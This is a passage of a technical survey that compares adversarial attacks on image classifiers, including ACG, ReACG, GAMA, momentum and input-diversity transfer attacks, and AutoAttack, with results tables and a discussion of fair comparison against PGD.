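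The network with the 6.1-point gain fits this account. On that network, Croce and Hein found that aiming APGD at nine wrong classes in turn left 41.74% robust accuracy, compared with 50.26% for untargeted APGD, both with the DLR loss. ACG, which was also untargeted, left 44.23%. When Yamamura and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's cross-entropy APGD with ACG, the success rate changed by at most 0.04 points on seven of eight networks and rose by 0.3 points on the other. The changes were presumably small because AutoAttack already includes attacks aimed at chosen classes.

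To measure how widely a run searches, they defined a Diversity Index. It takes the ten most recent points of a run and joins every pair no farther apart than a distance θ. For each point, it then computes the share of pairs of its neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. The average of these shares is the clustering coefficient C(θ), which is 1 when the points fall into separate tight groups. The index is

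DI = (1/M) ∫ (1 − C(θ)) dθ, from θ = 0 to θ = M

where M is the largest distance between two points of the allowed set. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the points do not cluster. ACG had a higher index than APGD on the networks they plotted, especially while the step was long. On the one network where APGD won, ACG's index was unusually low.

However, the index also depends on how far a run moves. Once θ reaches D, the largest distance among the ten points, every pair is joined and C(θ) = 1, so the index cannot exceed D/M. Yamamura and colleagues had already found that ACG moves farther per step, while projection cancels more of APGD's movement. ACG's higher index partly reflects this same difference in movement.

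They came closer to a causal test by switching the direction rule mid-run on the network with the largest gain. The table shows the attack success rate for each step size at which they switched. APGD alone reached 49.67% and ACG alone 55.77%.

| Order of directions | Change at ε | At ε/2 | At ε/4 | At ε/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, then conjugate | 50.85% | 49.70% | 49.66% | 49.66% |
| Conjugate, then gradient | 55.77% | 55.84% | 55.80% | 55.80% |

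Using the conjugate direction only while the step was 2ε gave the entire gain, and introducing it afterwards gave almost none. In that opening phase, which lasts for at least 22 of the 100 steps, ACG jumps between corners of the cube. PGD with a fixed step of 2ε and the same loss left 51.09% accuracy on this network in Croce and Hein's tests, whereas ACG left 44.23%, so jumping alone isn't enough. The conjugate rule seems to lead to more useful corners, and the wrong class is largely settled by the time the steps get short.

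A further experiment suggests that the classical theory of ridges does not explain ACG's success. Under that theory it is better to replace a negative β, which subtracts the previous direction, with zero. Many conjugate gradient methods do so because it makes convergence easier to prove. When Yamamura and colleagues made this change, which affected 30% to 41% of steps, ACG's success rate on the same network fell from 55.77% to 50.68%, and on two others the attack became slightly weaker than APGD. ACG therefore depends on the steps that subtract the previous direction.

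### ReACG: a longer opening phase

In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of β over 10,000 images was below 10 at several steps but reached about 500 at others. When β is that large, the new direction is almost a multiple of the old one, so the sign step repeats or reverses the last move and the current gradient has little effect.

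Their attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), checks whether β is larger in size than the average ratio between the coordinates of the gradient and those of the previous direction. If it is, ReACG recomputes β from gradients rescaled to length 1 and keeps the new value if it is smaller. (The formula for β printed in the 2024 paper has an extra minus sign compared with the 2022 version. As printed, it would add the old direction where ACG subtracts it.)

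ReACG also changes the spacing of the checkpoints, which Yamamura and colleagues tuned with an automatic search on five CIFAR-10 networks. The first checkpoint moved from 22% to 43% of the run, which nearly doubles the minimum length of the phase with a step of 2ε. That phase accounted for ACG's gain in the earlier experiment.

They compared ReACG, ACG and APGD on ten networks each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with one run of 100 steps from the clean image, so no attack had a random start. ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy on 25 of the 30 networks with the margin loss and on 28 with DLR, including all ten ImageNet networks with both losses. On ImageNet with the margin loss, its robust accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than ACG's and 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than APGD's. A difference of 0.2 points is only ten of the 5,000 images, but ReACG is unlikely to have done better on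 all ten networks by luck, and none of them were used for tuning.

The exceptions were mostly CIFAR networks that combine two models. On one of them, robust accuracy was 69.42% under APGD and 70.10% under ReACG. ReACG's advantage also depends on the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original ACG overtook ReACG at 400 or more steps, while on ImageNet ReACG stayed ahead up to 1,000. ReACG's checkpoints were chosen by a search that used short runs, and its long opening phase may waste steps in longer runs.

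### Changing the loss instead

If ACG works mainly by reaching other wrong classes, a better loss might achieve the same with PGD's ordinary direction. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried this with the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA). Let p(x) be the vector of class probabilities for the clean image and p(x + δ) the vector for the perturbed one. GAMA maximises

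largest wrong probability − true probability + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

The last term, a relaxation term, rewards any change in the probabilities. Its weight λ falls steadily from 50 to 0 over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the remaining steps use an ordinary margin loss. The idea comes from graduated optimisation, which starts with a smoother version of a difficult function and gradually restores the original.

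The gradient shows what the extra term does. It is 2λ times the sum over the classes of

(pᵢ(x + δ) − pᵢ(x)) ∇pᵢ

Suppose λ = 50 and the probability of a wrong class has risen from 0.05 to 0.10. The term gives that class a weight of 5, while the margin gives the leading wrong class a weight of 1 and the others 0. Early in the run, the attack can therefore push towards several classes at once, with more weight on those whose probability has already risen. Jitter has a similar effect because it adds random noise to the class weights.

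GAMA still starts randomly, by moving each pixel by +ε or −ε. At the clean image, all the differences are zero and the relaxation term has no gradient, so the noise creates differences for the term to amplify. The attack then takes ordinary sign steps of size 2ε, and divides the step size by 10 after step 60 and again after step 85.

On each of ten CIFAR-10 defences, one run of GAMA lowered robust accuracy by 0.75 to 2.8 points more than five runs of APGD with the DLR loss, using a fifth of the gradient evaluations. With GAMA's better loss, random restarts added little, as five restarts lowered robust accuracy by only another 0.1 to 0.35 points.

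Six of these networks also appear in the ACG experiments. The table compares robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The first three attacks each used one run of 100 steps, and the last used one such run for each of the five most likely wrong classes.

| CIFAR-10 network | APGD, margin | ACG, margin | GAMA | MultiTargeted, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 60.62% | 60.32% | 59.81% | 59.86% |
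| Pruned network | 58.25% | 57.93% | 57.51% | 57.48% |
| MART | 58.15% | 57.88% | 57.19% | 56.80% |
| Pre-training | 56.47% | 56.03% | 55.24% | 55.06% |
| Early-stopped adversarial training | 55.31% | 54.75% | 53.77% | 53.59% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 52.31% | 51.57% | 50.04% | 49.76% |

ACG's direction gained 0.3 to 0.7 points over APGD, and GAMA gained a further 0.4 to 1.5. One GAMA run was slightly stronger than five runs of ACG on all six networks. It came within 0.4 points of MultiTargeted, which used five times the computation. The APGD and ACG figures come from Yamamura and colleagues and the others from Sriramanan and colleagues, so small differences in implementation may contribute to the gaps. Neither group combined the conjugate direction with GAMA's loss.

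Sriramanan and colleagues took GAMA apart on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, using one run of 100 steps:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| PGD, margin between logits | 54.19% |
| PGD, margin between probabilities | 53.94% |
| PGD, margin and relaxation term | 53.73% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% |

Replacing cross-entropy with a margin accounts for 1.42 of the 2.32 points, about three fifths. The relaxation term adds 0.21 on its own. Sriramanan and colleagues say that the decay of λ and the random ±ε start both help further, but the table doesn't show how the last 0.44 points divide between them. Five random restarts of PGD with cross-entropy gained 0.34 points, less than a quarter of the gain from switching to a margin, which required no extra computation.

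With only ten steps, GAMA's loss had no advantage over the probability margin (accuracy was 54.95% with GAMA's loss and 54.87% with the margin), and the step rule mattered more. Sriramanan and colleagues also tried the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces δ with (1 − γ)δ + γε · sign(g). Each step moves every pixel a fraction γ of the way to one end of its allowed interval, starting with γ = 0.5, so the perturbation stays inside the ball without projection. This version lowered accuracy to 54.27% in ten steps, but at 100 steps it was slightly weaker than GAMA with ordinary sign steps.

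### One loss first, then another

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) changes APGD's loss during the run. Its hybrid attack uses cross-entropy for the single gradient that initialises APGD, then DLR in the main loop. An extended version adds a few steps at the start of the loop that push the image away from the class the network ranks tenth, until the tenth-ranked class stays the same.

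They tested 12 networks. The table gives robust accuracy for four of them, each with one run of 100 steps at ε = 8/255. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs. The last column gives results for APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | DLR, then cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Extended hybrid | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 69.55% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
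| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 43.01% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 67.51% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 36.45% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

The order of the losses mattered most on TinyImageNet, where starting with cross-entropy left accuracy 5.0 points lower than starting with DLR.

The extended hybrid came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 of the 12 networks and within 0.7 on SVHN. On the four networks in the table, it took between a fifth and a seventh of the time that targeted APGD took. On CIFAR-10, for example, it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for targeted APGD and 276 for ordinary APGD with DLR.

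Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss to start with and DLR the better one to continue with. Their results support the claim about DLR more clearly than the one about cross-entropy. Starting with DLR also improved the attack that continued with cross-entropy, on all eight networks where they tried it. Switching losses after the first gradient helped in both directions, so the benefit may come from the switch itself.

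The best-point rule could also account for some of the gain. Cross-entropy is never negative, and DLR is never positive while the network classifies the image correctly. If the hybrid keeps its best-loss record when it switches to DLR, no later point can beat that record until the attack succeeds, and every halving sends the run back to its starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't say whether they reset the record. Repeating the test with a reset would show how much of the gain comes from the initial gradient.

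The extra steps in the extended hybrid resemble ODI's opening steps, except that the hybrid picks its class from the network's ranking instead of drawing random class weights. With these steps, the extended hybrid lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points more than the simple hybrid. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not compare them with random weights, so it is unknown whether the ranking gives a better opening direction than random weights do.

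## Does randomness help more when the attack must transfer to another model?

When an attacker has the target's gradients, a better loss or step rule usually improves the attack more than randomness does. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks those gradients because the target's parameters are unknown. The attacker instead computes the perturbation on a source model, often with a different architecture, and submits it to the target.

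### A different aim

Let g be the gradient of the source's loss and h the gradient of the target's. To first order, the sign step ε · sign(g) changes the target's loss by

ε(h₁ · sign(g₁) + … + h_d · sign(g_d)) = ε‖h‖₁(2a − 1)

where a is the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies on pixels where g and h have the same sign. In a white-box attack a is 100%. At 60%, the step raises the target's loss by only a fifth as much, and at 50% it does nothing. Guesmi and Shafique also link transfer to the alignment of the two gradients, but they measure it by the squared cosine of the angle between them. That measure rates opposite gradients as perfectly aligned, although a perturbation from one model would then lower the other's loss.

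When an attack must transfer, a local maximum of the source model's loss is poor if the target model's loss lacks it, however high it is. Suppose an image has a single pixel, perturbed by δ, and both models' losses have a broad hill that peaks at 1 when δ = −2 and falls linearly to 0 at δ = −4 and δ = 0. The source's loss also has a spike of height 2 at δ = 3, only 0.4 wide at its base. If each model errs when its loss exceeds 0.5, the best white-box attack on the source ends at the top of the spike, where the target still classifies the image correctly. Averaging the source's loss over noise drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] lowers the spike to 0.2 but the hill only to 0.75, so the best attack on the averaged loss ends at the top of the hill and fools both models.

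When an attack must transfer, even the source model's exact gradient is an unreliable guide to the target model's gradient. Averaging gradients over random samples might therefore help on a smooth source model as well as a rough one, but it can't remove a source-specific component that is the same in every sample.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, showed on ImageNet that a stronger white-box attack can transfer worse. On Inception v3, single-step FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of test images and the basic iterative method (I-FGSM) on 100%. On Inception v4, the same perturbations succeeded on 28.2% of images for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM for 22 of their 24 pairs of source and target models.

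They attribute this to overfitting to the source model, but the size of the perturbations may also contribute. I-FGSM with T steps of ε/T moves a pixel by the full ε, as FGSM does, only if the pixel's gradient has the same sign at every step. With ten steps, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 0.4ε from its original value.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to I-FGSM. It starts at the clean image with m = 0, and each step computes

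m ← μm + ∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₁

δ ← δ + (ε/T) · sign(m)

Dividing by the sum of absolute gradient values gives every step's gradient the same total weight. With μ = 1, a common setting, m is the unweighted sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and with μ = 0 the attack reduces to I-FGSM. MI-FGSM uses no randomness, and each step needs one gradient evaluation.

MI-FGSM attacks built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, more than twice I-FGSM's share, while white-box success stayed at 100%. MI-FGSM also had the highest transfer success on all 24 pairs of source and target models.

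Momentum also makes the perturbation larger within the same ball, because the sign of a running sum changes less often than the sign of a single gradient. Image-quality figures in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) imply that, at ε = 16/255, MI-FGSM's root-mean-square change per pixel was about 45% larger than PGD's. Size affects transfer, since halving the radius lowered PGD's success rate from 79.6% to 53.9% when attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet121. Part of the gain from momentum may therefore come from using more of the allowed change. Scaling PGD's perturbations up to the same average size would separate the effect of size from any gain due to a better direction.

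More steps can make transfer worse. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the basic iterative method's transfer success falls with more steps, while MI-FGSM's levels off. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's transfer success could also fall after converging within about ten steps.

### Gradients from noisy neighbours

In 2018 Wu and colleagues proposed a variance-reduced attack that takes each sign step along the smoothed gradient, which white-box attackers use on rough losses:

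ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(x + δ + ξᵢ)

Each ξᵢ is a new sample of Gaussian noise, and each step requires N gradient evaluations. The noise is meant to remove details specific to the source model.

Variance tuning combines neighbours with momentum. It measures how far the average gradient around an image differs from the gradient at the image itself:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(x + δ + ξᵢ) − ∇L(x + δ)

The attack VMI-FGSM then adds V to the current gradient before updating the momentum:

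m ← μm + (∇L(x + δ) + V) / ‖∇L(x + δ) + V‖₁

The noise is uniform, and in Zhao and colleagues' settings it ranges from −1.5ε to 1.5ε. Each step requires N + 1 evaluations for N neighbours, or 21 with the usual 20.

If V comes from the current image, the two copies of ∇L(x + δ) cancel and only the average over neighbours remains. The attack is then the variance-reduced attack with momentum added and a different kind of noise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The original 2021 algorithm takes V from the previous step, so the two gradients only partly cancel.

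Some attacks designed to transfer may owe their effectiveness to random inputs and averaging rather than to the mechanisms their inventors proposed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) reach this conclusion in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They compared variance tuning with a baseline that averaged gradients over copies of the image with uniform noise added, using the same number of backward passes per step. The baseline transferred better, leaving the target models with lower average accuracy. Two other attacks that average over random copies, IR and TAIG, also did worse than baselines that used the same random changes and number of passes.

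### Random resizing and padding

The diverse-inputs method (DI) changes the image's geometry instead of adding noise. At each step it computes

g = ∇L(T(x + δ))

where T enlarges the image by a random factor and pads it to a fixed size. Zhao and colleagues use factors between 1 and 1.1 and apply the transformation with probability 0.7, otherwise leaving the image alone. The gradient passes back through the resizing to the original pixels, so the perturbation keeps its normal size and position. One random copy per step costs one gradient evaluation, and an average over N copies costs N.

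The calculation is the same as in EOT, but the attacker introduces the randomness, and the target model need not resize its inputs. A perturbation that works at many sizes and positions presumably depends less on how one particular network processes the pixels.

The type of randomness matters even when attacks use the same amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues found that, with 20 copies per step, DI transferred from Inception v3 to ResNet-50 on 76.46% of images, compared with 68.62% for variance tuning. DI with one copy succeeded on 65.38%, less than variance tuning with 20, but only because variance tuning used about twenty times as much computation.

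The proposed explanation for DI's lead is that it varies the inputs more, as measured by the change in the model's highest logit. This change is 0.23 for DI and 0.000091 for the noise in variance tuning. But random scaling of pixel values produced a change of 0.00039, about four times as much as the noise, and still transferred less well from ResNet-50 to DenseNet121 (93.8%, compared with 95.4%). The measure distinguishes DI from the other methods but doesn't explain how the others rank.

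### HMCAM's transfer results

Wang and colleagues introduced HMCAM, a momentum attack that randomly accepts or rejects the end point of each round. They also generated perturbations on ResNet32 and tested them on other CIFAR-10 networks, using the same radius and total of 100 steps as in their white-box tests. The success rates below are shares of all attacked images.

| Attack | DenseNet121 | Adversarially trained ResNet32 |
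|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.50% | 4.60% |
| PGD with momentum | 61.01% | 7.44% |
| HMCAM's steps, one round of 100 | 64.12% | 9.56% |
| HMCAM, two rounds of 50 | 65.20% | 10.01% |

The four attacks were almost equally strong on ResNet32 itself, so HMCAM's advantage appears only in transfer. HMCAM beat PGD with momentum on all 16 pairs of source and target models, by 3.1 points on average.

Most of this gain is deterministic, since 2.1 of the 3.1 points come from the single round, which has no random acceptance. The second round adds the other 1.0, but it also restarts HMCAM's long opening steps, so that point can't be attributed to randomness either. VGG16 is the exception among the source models. On VGG16, the single round was no better on average than PGD with momentum, and nearly all the gain came from the second round, as most of it did in the white-box attack on the same network.

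Computing the perturbation on several source models gained more than either change. With ResNeXt as the target, HMCAM succeeded on 63.87% of images using its best single source model, while Wang and colleagues report 83.07% for perturbations computed on an ensemble of the other networks. Each step then needs a gradient from every network in the ensemble. The attack again averages several gradients, but they differ because they come from different models rather than because of random noise.

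Against the adversarially trained network, HMCAM more than doubled PGD's success and still failed on 90% of images.

### What survives equal cost and newer architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues used one protocol for their 2026 benchmark: 1,000 ImageNet-style images, ResNet-50 as the source model, ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. Their targets include two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention layers instead of convolutions. They measure success as the share of all test images that the target misclassifies.

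| Attack | Random choice | Gradients per step | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | none | 1 | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | none | 1 | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | none | 1 | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MI-FGSM with DI | size and padding | 1 | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | noise | about 21 | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
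| EMI-FGSM | none | several | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 53.1% |

Comparing MI-FGSM with and without DI gives the clearest evidence that randomness helps transfer. Both versions use ten gradient evaluations, and DI's random resizing gained 13 to 20 points on these four targets. In white-box attacks on well-trained robust networks, no random change to PGD's start or steps has gained as much for the same amount of computation. Resizing also helped against the transformers, where it added more than momentum had.

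VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM with DI were level on the two convolutional networks, although VMI-FGSM used about 21 times the computation. VMI-FGSM led by 4.4 points on ViT and 8.2 on Swin, but the benchmark doesn't show whether DI would close that gap if it used as many copies of each image. Zhao and colleagues compared DI with variance tuning, both without momentum and with 50 steps of five copies. When the attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT, DI succeeded on 36.9% of images, variance tuning on 35.9% and PGD on 21.2%. MI-FGSM reached 31.4% with ten evaluations instead of 250, so it achieved about two thirds of DI's gain over PGD with 4% of DI's computation.

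EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points spaced along the previous step's direction, so its samples aren't random. It beat VMI-FGSM on both convolutional networks, matched it on Swin and did worse on ViT. Averaging gradients over other points evidently helps whether or not the points are random.

Several newer attacks score far higher. OPS, which combines random perturbations with transformations of the input, succeeded on 90.6% of images against ViT and 96.3% against Swin. Wang, Ge and colleagues caution that many recent attacks rely on computing gradients on many copies, and they recommend reporting how much computation this takes. Their own results tables don't report it, so they don't show whether OPS would still lead at equal computation. They also found that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM did no better.

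Li and colleagues compared attacks using equal compute on a wider range of architectures. Their ten models included four transformers and a network without convolutions or attention, and each model served in turn as the source with the others as targets. Each attack ran for 100 steps at ε = 8/255, with one gradient evaluation per step. The targets' average accuracy was 91.58% under I-FGSM and 42.42% under the best combination of random transformations and momentum. The transformations were added noise, random resizing, random shifts and the random removal of patches from the perturbation. The choice between three forms of momentum changed the result by only 0.04 percentage points.

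More randomness sometimes made attacks transfer worse. Adding random scaling to the best combination raised the targets' accuracy to 43.12%, and mixing in other images as well raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that the transformed images had become too unlike normal inputs. In most of their combinations, PGD's random start also transferred slightly worse than starting from the clean image.

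### Robust targets

The large gains mostly concern ordinary networks. Zhao and colleagues tested one adversarially trained ImageNet model that already misclassified 22.2% of the clean test images. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 raised this error hardly at all, to 22.6% with MI-FGSM, 22.8% with variance tuning and 22.9% with DI. PGD's left it at 22.1%. When they instead computed perturbations on an adversarially trained source, the target misclassified 62.0%. Choosing a source that resembles the target gained about 40 points, while randomising the gradient gained less than one. (The radius in these tests was 16/255, twice the one used to train the target.)

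The radius also matters for transfer, because a large lead over PGD can mostly disappear at a smaller radius. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested transfer between robust classifiers. At ε = 16/255, the radius most transfer papers use, PGD's average success was 6.2%, while attacks designed for transfer reached up to 71.9%. At 4/255, the usual radius for white-box tests on ImageNet, the strongest attack averaged only 14.3%.

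### Why transfer results can't rank white-box attacks

A white-box evaluation has to find adversarial examples even on narrow spikes in the loss that no other model shares. Attacks that avoid these spikes tend to transfer better, so the weaker white-box attack can be the stronger transfer attack. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM to all four targets in the table. On the source model, FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%, so an evaluator who chose FGSM for its better transfer would miss about half of the errors.

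Momentum can also improve transfer while weakening white-box attacks. It more than doubled transfer success in Dong and colleagues' main example, but in Zheng and colleagues' white-box tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD with momentum was weaker than plain PGD at both radii. The best number of steps also differs. Zhao and colleagues stop momentum attacks after ten steps because more can hurt transfer, while white-box attacks on robust models often need a hundred or more.

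The white-box columns in transfer papers don't supply the missing evidence either. On the undefended ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM all succeeded on more than 99% of images, so their success rates are too close to 100% to distinguish them.

A transferred perturbation can still be useful in a white-box evaluation, because any error it causes within the perturbation limit counts. Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure on ImageNet this way. DiffPure misclassified 8.3% of clean images and 13.1% of images perturbed by PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, but 69.4% when the source model was adversarially trained.

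## How are new attacks compared with PGD, and when is the comparison fair?

Researchers usually compare a new attack with PGD by running both on the same network, with the same radius and test images, and reporting the robust accuracy under each. The attack that leaves the lower accuracy is stronger. The result is easy to check, because each perturbed image either fools the network or doesn't. It is harder to tell whether the new idea made the attack stronger, since the two runs may also differ in computation, loss, step size or the point each attack returns.

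### From one network to a leaderboard

In 2017, Madry and colleagues invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network whose weights they kept secret. Each entry was a file with one perturbed version of each of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They released the weights that October, then ranked white-box attacks on the network and accepted entries until May 2022. They also ran a CIFAR-10 challenge in the same format, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

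The table gives some of the white-box entries for MNIST.

| Attack | Date of entry | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| DAA | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with ODI | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

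Restarting PGD lowered accuracy by 2.90 points. All the new attacks of the next four years together lowered it by only another 1.62 points, and the top three entries differ by just six images.

The format fixed the network, the radius and the images, but not the amount of computation. A file of perturbed images proves that the errors exist, but it doesn't show how many gradient evaluations the attacker needed to find them. Entrants could also tune their attacks to this one network. One entry, at 88.56%, merged the results of DAA runs with several settings.

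RobustBench reverses this arrangement by running one standard attack, AutoAttack, on many networks. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 list for the maximum norm had 98 defended classifiers and one undefended classifier. The best kept 73.71% accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 challenge network was in 79th place with 44.04%. Researchers can also use the collection to test new attacks on the same trained networks. Yamamura and colleagues, for example, compared ACG with APGD on 64 of them.

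### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein chose attacks that tend to fail on different networks.

| Part | What it does | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss of the true class, without restarts | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
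| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of those classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes without using gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

The second part uses a version of DLR that targets a chosen class t, dividing z_t − z_y by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the third and fourth largest. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) approximates the boundary between the true class and the target class with a flat surface and moves towards it. FAB succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the radius.

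The next table gives the robust accuracy of five networks under each part, along with the figure reported in the defence's own paper or, for the two rows labelled adversarial training, on the challenge leaderboards.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
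| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks gave accuracies within half a point of each other. On the other networks, at least one attack in the ensemble missed many of the errors that another found. FAB found no errors on the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack was the strongest. On the bilateral network, the ensemble reduced accuracy 1.84 points further than its strongest attack did alone, because the attacks succeeded on different images.

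Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack using 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences. For these, they averaged 20 gradients per step for APGD and left out FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that the model's noise can undo them. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

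Some of these corrections reversed the ranking of the defences. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, but its corrected accuracy was 26.93%, far below that of the plain adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat.

### Why beating PGD is no longer enough

In the 2020 study, one CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% against both targeted APGD and FAB. A new attack that lowered this network's accuracy to 70% would beat the cross-entropy attack by about 19 points, but would still fail on 70% of the images, all of which targeted APGD and FAB can cause the network to misclassify.

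The shortfall is smaller on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it still exceeds most of the gains from random starts or steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight training methods with PGD at three step counts and with AutoAttack. The table gives results for four of them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. HICAT is the method the paper proposes, and DHAT is its predecessor.

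| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.25% | 55.48% | 55.45% | 50.67% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 57.80% | 57.21% | 57.07% | 51.90% |
| DHAT | 60.49% | 59.95% | 59.87% | 53.10% |
| HICAT | 61.87% | 61.42% | 61.11% | 54.56% |

For all eight methods, AutoAttack left accuracy between 4.2 and 6.9 points lower than 20-step PGD did. The gap was 4.5 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.0 to 4.7 on ImageNet. Going from 20 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point in every case, so a lack of steps does not explain PGD's weakness here. An attack that lowers accuracy by one point more than 20-step PGD on such a network achieves at most a quarter of AutoAttack's improvement.

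PGD can also exaggerate the differences between defences. HICAT's lead over MART was 5.9 points under 20-step PGD but 3.9 under AutoAttack. The ranking stayed mostly the same, though a few methods with close scores changed places.

Recent papers differ in how far they rely on PGD. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) treats AutoAttack as the standard benchmark and uses it alongside PGD, partly because a network trained against one attack may not resist others. Durgule uses PGD alone, with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts, and leaves AutoAttack to future work.

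### How much AutoAttack still misses

AutoAttack's figure is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a few networks have a proven lower bound as well. Croce and Hein's most robust MNIST network kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and formal verification guarantees at least 93.32%, so no attack could lower its accuracy by more than another 0.64 points. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% under AutoAttack and a guarantee of 32.24%. Both networks were trained to be easy to verify, so AutoAttack's figure may be further from the true robust accuracy for other networks.

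RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each network. In April 2026, this accuracy was below AutoAttack's figure for 16 of the 99 entries. For 11 of the 16, the lower figure came from adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack, which reduced accuracy by at most 0.13 points. New attacks can improve very little on AutoAttack against an ordinary adversarially trained network.

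The gap was larger for the other five, between 0.37 and 11.10 points. These defences mostly have unusual components. Two of them add an operation called MeanSparse to an existing network, and the stronger attack on them replaces this operation's gradient with an approximation. For a defence that uses a neural differential equation, APGD perturbations transferred from a related network lowered accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. That defence would rank fifth by AutoAttack's figures but ranks 16th by the lowest known ones. The k-winners-take-all network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under one run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

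AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, as Croce and Hein describe it. A new attack that is weaker than AutoAttack can still be useful if it needs much less computation, for instance for adversarial training. Showing that advantage requires an accurate count of the computation each attack uses.

### Counting the computation

The number of gradient evaluations for an image that survives the whole attack is

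runs × steps per run × gradients per step

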